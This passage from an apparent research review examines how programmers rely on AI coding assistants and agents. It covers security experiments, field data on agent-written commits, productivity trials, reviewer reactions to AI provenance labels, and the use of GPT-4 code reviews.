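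Chance must account for some of the disagreement, because the Stanford experiment had only 14 control participants and Asare and colleagues had only 25 participants in total. But chance alone does not easily explain the gap between Stanford and Jost and colleagues. Across all tasks in the Stanford experiment, the assistant multiplied the odds of a secure answer by an estimated 0.28 to 1.02. For Jost and colleagues, the ranges for avoiding a flaw are 0.88 to 1.93 with free Gemini and 1.06 to 2.25 with paid Gemini. The Stanford range barely overlaps the range for free Gemini and does not overlap the one for paid Gemini. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined success differently, but the tasks and models probably account for part of the gap.

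The first half of the Stanford result, that people write less secure code with an AI assistant, has not held up as a general claim. It may still be true for encryption with the model used in the Stanford study.

### Confidence with and without AI

The Stanford study also found that people with an assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure. Mousavi and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they had solved it securely. With Copilot, 31 of the 44 answers were "agree" or "strongly agree", the same number as without it. Copilot users were more confident on the OAuth task and less confident on the encrypted connection task, and the two differences cancelled out.

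Participants said their code was insecure in three of 44 answers when they had used Copilot, compared with eight when they had not. This fits the Stanford result, but Copilot's effect on the self-assessments was not statistically significant.

In the Gemini experiment, people rated the security of their own code at 5.23 out of 7 on average without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. This order fits the Stanford result, but the gaps are small, and Jost and colleagues report no test of them. The AI groups' code also scored slightly higher, so their slightly greater confidence may have been justified. On the harder problem in the experiment by Asare and colleagues, people with Copilot were more confident than those without it and also had higher security scores, so their greater confidence may have been justified too.

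The evidence that AI makes people more confident is weak, but there is much better evidence that people overrate the security of their code with or without AI. All 44 developers who worked with Copilot wrote insecure code both with and without it, yet they called the code secure in about 70% of their answers. The freelancers in the Gemini experiment gave themselves more than 5 out of 7 but avoided only about two flaws in five. Some of what looks like misplaced trust in AI may be overconfidence that people would have had anyway.

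### Coding agents in real projects

None of the experiments in the table gave people a coding agent. The silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did, but it had no comparison group without one.

Field data cover newer tools, but with much less control over who uses them and for what. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. They ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) to count new security warnings. The scanner found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines when an agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 when people had written all of it.

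There are several reasons not to read this as the effect of using an agent:

- The developers had chosen to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own project.
- People decide which work to hand to an agent. Baumann and colleagues did not adjust the warning rates for the kind of task or project, and they report no significance test for them.
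- A scanner matches patterns in code, so a warning isn't necessarily a flaw that anyone could exploit. A single rule, about how projects refer to outside components in their automated GitHub workflows, produced 33% of the warnings.
- The "human-only" commits came from sessions in which people still used an agent, for example to explain code or find bugs. They are not a group without AI.

Commit size may also matter. The overall rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure covers the same commits, the almost wholly agent-written ones contributed only a few percent of the added lines, even though they came from 41% of the sessions, so the human-only commits must have been very large. If some of those contained data files or copied libraries, which add many lines but few warnings, the human-only rate would look low regardless of how carefully people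 write code.

When people and agents both contributed to the committed code, the rate was 0.15, close to the human-only figure. These sessions are the most similar in the data to the experiments, in which people typed some of the code themselves and edited much of the rest, and the rate is consistent with what most of the experiments found. The rate was higher only when people had written almost none of the code. Such sessions grew from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to more than half in the most recent months.

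## Why do programmers accept code they have not fully checked?

Programmers usually check AI-written code, but mostly with quick checks that show only that the code looks familiar or that it runs. Errors that these checks miss take longer to find, and programmers often have no particular reason to look for them when they accept the code. This explanation fits most of what researchers have observed, although few have tested any single cause in an experiment.

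### From suggestion to accepted code

The most detailed observations date from 2022, when GitHub Copilot showed suggestions in gray text whenever a programmer paused. The programmer pressed Tab to accept a suggestion or typed something else to reject it. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 people, mostly academics, talk through what they were doing as they used Copilot for programming tasks in four languages.

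Programmers in the study worked with Copilot in two ways. In *acceleration*, they already knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to type it faster. They glanced at each suggestion for function names or structures they expected, such as a loop. One participant wanted a recursive function and immediately rejected a suggestion that used a loop. Another dismissed 16 lines of code after four seconds.

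In *exploration*, programmers didn't know how to proceed and used Copilot to find an approach or an unfamiliar library function. They checked this code more carefully by reading it line by line, running it, looking up documentation, or relying on a type checker, which automatically finds certain mistakes, such as using text where the program needs a number. One participant trusted the type checker so much that they never ran their program. Participants spent 249 minutes exploring with Copilot and 105 minutes accelerating.

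Quickly matching a suggestion against the code they expect works well if programmers have the right code in mind, but it can't catch a mistake in what they expect. For example, a programmer who didn't know that two dots in a path can lead out of a directory might have expected the same faulty path check that the assistant wrote in the Stanford experiment.

Programmers also accept suggestions and check them later. For *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers used Copilot for about 12 minutes each, then watched recordings of their sessions and labeled what they had been doing. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%.

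The participants labeled 61 moments when they put off thinking about a suggestion. Some accepted the code to see it with its normal coloring, because Copilot showed suggestions in gray. Others needed to see more of the code, because Copilot sometimes suggested one line at a time and an early line could depend on a function it had not yet written. They checked the suggestion immediately after accepting it 53% of the time. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had put off checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting.

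Programmers often accepted a suggestion just to look at it properly, and many of the delayed checks led to changes. But in nearly half the cases they did something else first. The labels do not show whether they ever checked that code thoroughly, and Mozannar and colleagues did not examine whether it still had vulnerabilities.

Coding agents can now run the tests and correct their own errors before handing over the result, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* explains. In 2022, running a suggestion was a useful check because nobody had run it before. An agent's code may already have passed the available tests, in which case the programmer learns little by running them again. Any remaining errors are more likely to be ones that the tests don't cover.

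How much code a programmer has to check at once depends partly on how they use the agent. *Promises, Perils* summarizes Kumar and colleagues' study of 19 developers using the AI code editor Cursor. Some tried to give the agent the whole task, while others divided it into parts and had the agent do one at a time.

### When nobody asks for security

Programmers miss security flaws partly because they never ask the assistant for secure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes interviews with 15 professional engineers, held between November 2025 and January 2026. The researchers then watched 14 of them work with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to write code that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a bug that mixed up files when several people uploaded them at once. The instructions did not mention security, but the engineers had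 just discussed it in their interviews.

Even so, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, according to most of the paper, although one passage says that only 12 left it out. Only two found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that Gemini's profile code took the user's ID from the incoming request, so an attacker could change someone else's profile by sending that person's ID. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained, and the reply mentioned attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

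Some engineers described relevant vulnerabilities in the interview and then didn't mention them in their prompts, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The paper attributes this to the design of the tools. People ask an assistant for a function that performs a given task and leave security for review.

That may be right, but everyone in the study used AI, so it can't show whether the same engineers would have thought of security if they had written the code themselves. In the Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues, almost nobody prevented request forgery, with or without AI. The stakes in the study were also low, and one engineer who was happy with the result said he wouldn't have been happy with it in his actual job.

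Telling people that security matters doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford team told its participants this, but they still rarely mentioned security in their prompts.

*From Preventive to Reactive* also concludes that experience did not reliably predict who would find the problems. Of the two people who found them, one had entered the profession before AI assistants were common and the other as they were spreading. But with only two successes among 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of experience. Jost and colleagues, with many more participants, found that experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code.

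### Unfamiliar code that looks right

Code is harder to check when it uses an unfamiliar language or library. Some participants in *Grounded Copilot* opened a panel with up to ten alternative suggestions and gained confidence when the same function kept appearing. One, who had never used a particular networking library, was "pretty confident" for this reason. But all the suggestions came from the same model, so a mistake it tended to make could appear in every one. Some participants also assumed that Copilot put the best suggestion first, and one studied the first closely but only skimmed the rest.

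Another participant could not finish the task because Copilot had opened a file in read-only mode and the program then tried to write to it. They did not recognize the problem and spent a long time adding unrelated code. People checked more in exploration, but they didn't always know what to look for. Barke and colleagues did not find that unfamiliarity made people careless.

Code that looks well written may also discourage checking. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, one engineer's biggest worry was that code "can look correct but still be insecure". Another complained that AI sometimes described, very confidently, things that did not exist in the codebase. Appearance is a plausible cause because a quick check relies on names and structure, which AI tends to get right. But neither study compared how people handled the same error in polished and clumsy code, so they can't show how much appearance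 matters.

Programmers can accept code they have not fully checked even without high trust in AI. Most of the 15 engineers rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Some compared AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking, yet they did not consistently ask for secure code in their own sessions.

### The cost of checking

Checking code takes time now and may save time later, so skipping it can be reasonable. Suppose one suggestion in 20 contains an error that would take an hour to fix later. Checking all 20 would save that hour, or three minutes per suggestion. If each check takes five minutes, skipping the checks saves time overall.

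More checking is justified when an error could be a vulnerability, because the damage may be much greater and may harm the program's users. A programmer who considers only their own time will then check too little.

One engineer in *From Preventive to Reactive* admitted to becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading code line by line, but thought the productivity gains outweighed the security downsides. Several engineers said they reviewed code for live products more strictly than code for internal or experimental use.

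The effort of checking explains why people do not read everything, but it can lead to underreliance as well as overreliance, because people may also reject good code. In acceleration mode, participants in *Grounded Copilot* often dismissed long suggestions because reading them interrupted their work. Three of them had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because they found its constant suggestions distracting.

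### Passing tests and time pressure

Running tests takes much less effort than reading every line, so it is tempting to treat a passing test as proof that the code is right. In the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most hidden defects remained in the code even though the instructions warned participants about the limits of the visible checks.

Reviewers also rely on tests when the code doesn't come from AI. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed six patches (small code changes) for bugs in a Java charting program, with up to ten minutes for each patch. When asked what mattered most in their decisions, the students' most common answer, at about 45%, was whether the code worked and passed its tests.

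The researchers varied whether patches were labelled high or low priority and whether their author was described as a senior or junior developer. The paper's methods section and a figure caption also mention a comparison between help from Copilot and help from a colleague, but the results include no such comparison. The study is therefore evidence about urgency and reputation in code review, not about reliance on AI.

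| | High priority | Low priority | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on a patch | 449 seconds | 406 seconds | 0.04 |
| Time spent looking steadily at the material | 271 seconds | 236 seconds | 0.03 |
| Patches accepted | 56% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 63% | 0.3 |

The students spent longer on high-priority patches and rated them better overall, although the researchers had controlled for code quality. Neither a patch's priority nor the seniority of its author made a significant difference to how often the students accepted patches or made the right decision.

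Urgency changed how long the students spent and how they rated the code, but there is no clear evidence that it changed what they accepted. Yabesi and colleagues conclude that the students overlooked the influence of urgency on their decisions, because 68% of them said it had none. The acceptance rates give little reason to think those students were wrong.

This does not contradict the idea that time pressure leads to less checking, because a high-priority label marks a patch as important without giving reviewers less time. The limit was ten minutes in both cases. Researchers would have to vary the deadline to test time pressure.

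The other evidence for time pressure is what engineers say about their work. One engineer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* said that executives were pushing AI without understanding its vulnerabilities, and that people were accepting code blindly. Such pressure is plausible, but an interview can't show how much it affects what people accept.

### Misjudging speed

Programmers decide when to use AI partly by how much time they think it saves, and they can be badly wrong about that. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

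The developers listed real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, mostly using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

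Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in completion time and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of the AI, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Misjudging how much time AI saved is a different error from misjudging whether its code is correct. Developers can judge correctness by reading and testing the code, but to judge the time saved, they have to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI.

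There is also little sign that these developers accepted bad code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Their work went through each project's usual review, and the researchers saw similar quality with and without AI. This cleanup may partly explain why AI slowed them down. The trial shows that people can misjudge what AI does for them, but it isn't evidence of overreliance.

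In an earlier experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, 24 participants were not significantly faster with Copilot but clearly preferred it, according to Mozannar and colleagues. *Promises, Perils* reports that incorrect code made them fail tasks more often with Copilot than with ordinary code completion. They may have liked Copilot for other reasons, so their preference doesn't prove that they thought its code was right.

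The measured slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026):

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Time taken when AI was allowed | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
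| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include no effect, and METR (2026) calls the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some worked on other things while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

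METR thinks the people and tasks missing from its data probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before. But the update doesn't compare measured times with what developers believed, so it can't show whether they had become better at judging how much time they saved.

People believe that AI saves them a lot of time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR warns that such answers may be too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI increased the value of their work. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 result.

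In METR's newer pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No group worked without AI, so this result can't be compared directly with the slowdown in 2025.

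## Do reviewers judge code differently when told that an AI wrote it?

Reviewers treat code somewhat differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In experiments, they looked at it for longer, and students abandoned patches more often after hearing that they came from an AI. But the largest experiment found no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong code, the outcome that matters most for overreliance.

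### Why researchers use false labels

A *provenance label* marks code as written by a person or by an AI. Data from real projects can't isolate the label's effect on reviewers, because the code itself also differs. If reviewers reject a larger share of AI pull requests than human ones, they may be prejudiced, or the AI code may be worse.

Researchers separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code by showing reviewers identical code under different labels, so some of the labels must be false. Suppose 50 reviewers see a patch labeled as AI-written and 25 accept it, while another 50 see the same patch labeled as human-written and 30 accept it. Code quality can't explain the gap, although chance might.

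Experiments that put AI labels on human code also can't show whether AI makes mistakes that are unusually hard to spot. Most of them can't show whether a label improves review either, because they didn't measure how many known errors people caught with and without it.

### Longer looks at labeled code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it.

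The researchers chose seven passages of code, each 2 to 25 lines long. For each passage, some participants saw a label saying that an AI wrote it, and others saw no label. The label named a fictional chatbot and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

Participants' eyes rested longer on a passage when it had the label. The difference was negligible for very short passages and grew with the time the code needed. The label added about 5 seconds (a third) to a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds without it, and 15 seconds (60%) to a 25-line passage. The label's main coefficient in the statistical model was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56), which means about 39% more looking time (9% to 75%) before the model's adjustments for individual passages.

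Labeling code as AI-written did not change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading. They conclude that reviewers spent more time on labeled code but did not review it more thoroughly, although many participants said they had.

It is unknown whether the extra time did any good. The researchers put faults into the code to make the task realistic, but they did not check who found them, and they told participants that performance would not be assessed. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. That doesn't show that looking longer helps, since people may look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

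The extra time may have come from checking the code against its prompt rather than from suspicion. Labeled passages were highlighted and came with a prompt, while unlabeled passages had neither. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt, and some went back and forth between it and the code to see whether the AI had done what it was asked. Such checking takes time whoever wrote the code. An experiment that gave human-labeled code a similar description could separate the two explanations.

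In interviews afterward, 20 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had looked for different things depending on what they expected of AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and looked for style and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. Assuming the logic is sound is risky, because a reviewer who isn't looking for logical errors could miss one even after spending an extra minute on the code.

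Reviewers can also give code less benefit of the doubt when told that an AI wrote it. One game developer said that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason, but that the same complexity in an AI's code would stand out as odd.

### Abandoning a patch after learning its source

How long reviewers look at code doesn't show what they decide about it. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between patches for four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. After excluding people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks, they analyzed responses from 79 students and all 14 professionals.

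One vulnerability resembled the faulty path check in the Stanford experiment. An attacker could make a program that unpacked ZIP archives write to a neighboring directory whose name began with the name of the permitted one.

For each vulnerability, participants saw one patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but did not know that AI was involved. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that they could fix the problem. Participants chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them that an AI had written one patch and, falsely, that a person had written the other, and let them choose again. They labeled each participant's first choice as AI-written in two rounds and as human-written in the other two.

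| | Switched when their choice was labeled human | Switched when their choice was labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Everyone | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The overall difference is significant (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). People sometimes change their minds just because they get a second look, and the 6.5% is a rough estimate of how often. The AI label added about 11 percentage points to that. Still, participants kept their choice 83% of the time after hearing that an AI had written the code.

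The test treats the 372 decisions as independent, although each person made four. But everyone saw each label twice, so a few indecisive people can't easily explain the gap.

The professionals showed no difference between the labels, but there were only 14 of them. If they had switched away from AI-labeled patches as often as the students did, we would expect about five switches instead of two. That gap is too small to show that experience protects people from the bias.

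The timing of the label could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had already chosen and written down their reasons, which may have made them reluctant to switch. But being offered a second choice immediately after learning the source may have suggested to them that the source should matter.

In the written explanations after the second choice, 271 of the 372 answers (73%) did not comment on who had written the patches. In 36 of the other 101, participants said it made no difference to them, and none of those 36 answers came with a changed choice. Others were open about their preference. One wrote, "I am biased to let the human expert patch through".

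For 25 of the 44 switches, the explanation didn't mention the source, but the label may still have influenced the decision. Some of these switches were probably ordinary second thoughts, and Iannone and colleagues can't tell which.

In the first explanations, written before anyone saw a label, students cited security 49% of the time and professionals only 27%. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew both patches had passed the tests. If so, the professionals were relying on the kind of check that missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

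### Experiments with older repair tools

Researchers asked the same question about automated program repair, software that generates patches for known bugs, before language models became the main way to do it. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) had ten students review six patches to a Java charting program. Each student saw three patches labeled as a repair tool's work and three labeled as a human developer's, regardless of their true source.

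Students accepted 60% of the patches labeled as machine-written and 52% of those labeled as human-written (p = 0.7). Their accuracy was 65% with the machine label and 60% with the human label, and they took nearly the same time with both. With only ten people, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

The students seemed to look more at the code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. This was reasonable, because the tools of the time often produced patches that passed the available tests but were still wrong. But the evidence for this shift is shaky. Bertram and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the overall shift in attention, while the test statistic they print, F(1, 5) = 2.149, gives a p-value of about 0.20. One of the figures may be a misprint. Khojah and colleagues could not have seen such a shift, because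 they gave their participants no tests.

The two teams also interpret short eye movements differently. Bertram and colleagues expected distrust to make people search less efficiently, with shorter jumps between the points where their eyes rest, whereas Khojah and colleagues read short jumps as a sign of careful inspection. Neither team found that the label changed the jumps, but their disagreement is a reason for caution about the claim that reviewers were no more thorough.

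Other studies of repair tools point in different directions:

- Huang and colleagues tested 37 students, who accepted pull requests slightly less often when these carried a machine label, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).
- Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, compared reactions to repairs from people and from a tool called GenProg. The source significantly affected how trustworthy people found the repairs and whether they would use them. About 36% of the remarks on human repairs were positive, compared with 18% for GenProg.
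- Ryan and colleagues found that inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, according to Bertram and colleagues.
- Papotti and colleagues found that reviewers were more willing to accept patches from a specialized security tool than from a traditional repair tool, according to Iannone and colleagues.

The finding by Papotti and colleagues may help explain the other results. People react to what they believe about a particular tool, so telling them that a machine wrote the code may not have a fixed effect. For the same reason, reactions to the repair tools of 2020 are a poor guide to reactions to current coding agents. The recent experiments used a fictional chatbot or an unnamed language model, and naming a well-known model might produce a different result.

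### What reviewers say they do

Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The answers are self-reported, and nobody observed how the respondents actually review code.

| | Human-written pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
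| Would most often approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

About 65% of respondents rated AI-written pull requests as less trustworthy than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. This is a much stronger reaction than any of the experiments found.

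Part of the gap may come from the difference between what reviewers say and what they do. Many of the practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment also said they had reviewed AI-labeled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show this. Asking about human and AI code side by side in a questionnaire may also encourage people to contrast the two, although Rahman and colleagues let respondents say there was no difference.

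The reviewers' lower trust could also be justified. More than three quarters of them had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, and those may have been worse than their colleagues' work. They may also have considered things that a label experiment leaves out, such as whether the person submitting the code understands it and will maintain it. The survey can't separate prejudice from experience because the respondents didn't judge the same code under two labels.

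### Distrust and accuracy

A reviewer who sincerely distrusts AI-written code may still miss its errors. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 AI-written changes, 70 right and 30 wrong as in the earlier example, and the AI label makes the reviewer ten percentage points less likely to accept any change, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right changes accepted | 63 of 70 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
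| Wrong changes accepted | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 60% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 20% |

With the AI label, the reviewer rejects three more wrong changes but also seven more right ones. The reviewer is no better at telling them apart and still accepts most of the wrong changes. The extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong change does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a vulnerability, but probably not of a badly worded error message.

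The experiment that comes closest to measuring this is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026). The 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI, and how complex the code was.

Labeling code as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions. Complexity did have such an effect. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, and the label did not clearly change this. The label could still have a small effect, especially since only reviewers who saw an incorrect revision could accept one.

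This makes the eye-tracking result less reassuring. The label added the most looking time on complex code, which is also where Singh and colleagues found that people let more errors through. The two teams used different tasks, so the extra time may still help a little, but no one has shown that it does.

Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code from a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. But the students were fixing the code themselves, and a reviewer who only has to approve or reject a change may respond differently.

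Bias against AI code is also a reliance error. In the patch experiment, some participants abandoned the patch they had judged better because they thought an AI had written it. This did little harm because both patches were adequate. If only the AI's patch had worked, rejecting it would have left the vulnerability in place.

Participants who preferred the "human" patch gave it credit for a person's expertise, although a language model had written it. Reviewers might give the same undeserved credit to a programmer who submits AI-written code under their own name.

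## What happens when a reviewer starts from an AI's review?

Some software projects have an AI comment on a change before any person reviews it, so the reviewer has to judge the AI's comments as well as the code. In the main experiment on this, developers who started from an AI's review reported more issues than those who started without one, but they found no more of the defects the researchers had planted. It is less clear whether the AI's comments drew their attention away from the rest of the code.

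An AI review can mislead a reviewer in two ways. It may contain a wrong comment, which the reviewer passes on to the programmer. It may also miss a defect, and the reviewer may assume that code without a comment is fine. Both count as overreliance if the reviewer could have found the AI's mistake by checking.

### The GPT-4 experiment

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with and without an AI's comments. All but one were working as professional developers, and they averaged 11 years of programming experience.

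The researchers used six programs, including a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version of 75 to 528 lines. They injected 48 defects across the 12 versions. According to the percentages in the paper, about 34 of these were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program. The other 14 or so affected what the code did. One made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 to convert a number to hexadecimal.

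Each developer received three programs, one under each condition:

- With no AI review, they wrote their review from scratch.
- With a GPT-4 review, they started from the comments that ChatGPT gave when the researchers asked it for a detailed review of the program.
- With a complete review, they started from comments on every injected defect. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, had ChatGPT reword them, and told participants that an AI had generated them.

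Participants could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. Not everyone finished all three programs, so the team analyzed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the review they submitted (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
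| Injected defects in the submitted review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported about four more issues than those without an AI review (p = 0.01). But both groups found a median of 50% of the injected defects, even though the GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of them on average. Their reviews were also longer than those written without AI, at 28 sentences compared with 16.

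Tufano and colleagues also estimated how the GPT-4 review changed the odds of finding an injected defect, adjusting for the program, the type of defect and the reviewer's experience. Their estimate was almost no change, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half the odds to twice the odds. For a defect that reviewers normally find half the time, that is a detection rate between 33% and 66%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm, and the team warns that it may have had too few participants.

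The extra issues seem to have been mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the injected defects, 1.8 for other issues that people found without AI, and 1.6 for other issues from GPT-4. The team concluded that the AI review added low-severity issues without helping people find high-severity ones. However, the raters' agreement was only 0.315, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the small gap between the last two averages means little. "High-severity" is also too strong a term for defects that were mostly maintainability problems.

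### Did reviewers keep bad comments?

Tufano and colleagues state that reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, but they also report that reviewers kept an average of 7.1 issues out of 8.8, which is 81%. They don't explain the difference, though it may come from how they averaged. If one reviewer keeps all 4 comments from a short AI review and another keeps 7 of 14 from a long one, the average of their percentages is 75%, but together they keep only 11 of 18 comments, or 61%. Both published figures could be right if reviewers in the experiment deleted a larger share of the issues in long reviews.

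Either way, this figure is an acceptance rate and doesn't show how many accepted comments were correct. The outside developers rated how severe the issues were, but the paper doesn't report how many comments were simply wrong.

Reviewers may have kept poor comments. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, had GPT-4 Turbo review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. They examined 292 of the AI's comments that matched no human reviewer's comment and judged only about 40% meaningful. If GPT-4's comments on the small programs were no better, reviewers who kept more than 80% of them must have accepted many that were not worth making. The comparison is loose, because code with injected defects gives an AI more to find, and a reviewer may keep a harmless comment without finding it useful.

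Reviewers who received the complete review kept nearly every comment, and all the comments pointed to real defects, so the reviewers showed almost no underreliance. But the review contained no false comments, so this condition didn't test whether people would reject one.

### How much should the pair have found?

If the AI and the reviewer searched independently, they should together find more than either would alone. GPT-4 missed 58% of the injected defects and people without AI missed 50%, so both would miss 0.58 × 0.50 = 29%. The pair would find the rest:

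1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71, or 71%

The reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments found only 50%, about 8 percentage points more than the 42% GPT-4 found. If what they found had been independent of what GPT-4 found, they would have found half of the 58% it missed, adding 29 points.

The 71% is only an illustration, because it combines a mean (42%) with a median (50%). The two can differ a lot here because most programs contained few defects. For example, a reviewer of the Java maze generator, which had one injected defect, could score only 0% or 100%.

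The calculation also assumes that a defect GPT-4 finds is no easier for people than one it misses, but some defects are probably easy for both. The table below shows the results if half of the defects are easy and half are hard. In every row, people find 50% of all defects and the AI finds 42%.

| Gap between easy and hard defects | People find (easy, hard) | AI finds (easy, hard) | The pair finds |
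|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50% | 42%, 42% | 71% |
| Large | 80%, 20% | 70%, 14% | 63% |
| Extreme | 95%, 5% | 80%, 4% | 54% |

The AI adds less when the defects that are easy for it are also easy for the reviewer. At the extreme, GPT-4 would find only defects that people would have found without it, and the pair would find 50% of the defects, as in the experiment. The experiment's confidence interval of 33% to 66% excludes the 71% but includes the 63%. The interval is probably too narrow, because each reviewer judged several defects and the statistical model treated those judgments as independent.

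The result could therefore mean either that GPT-4 found mostly easy defects while people searched as carefully as before, or that it found defects people would have missed while people searched less. Telling these explanations apart would require checking how often reviewers without AI found the defects that GPT-4 missed.

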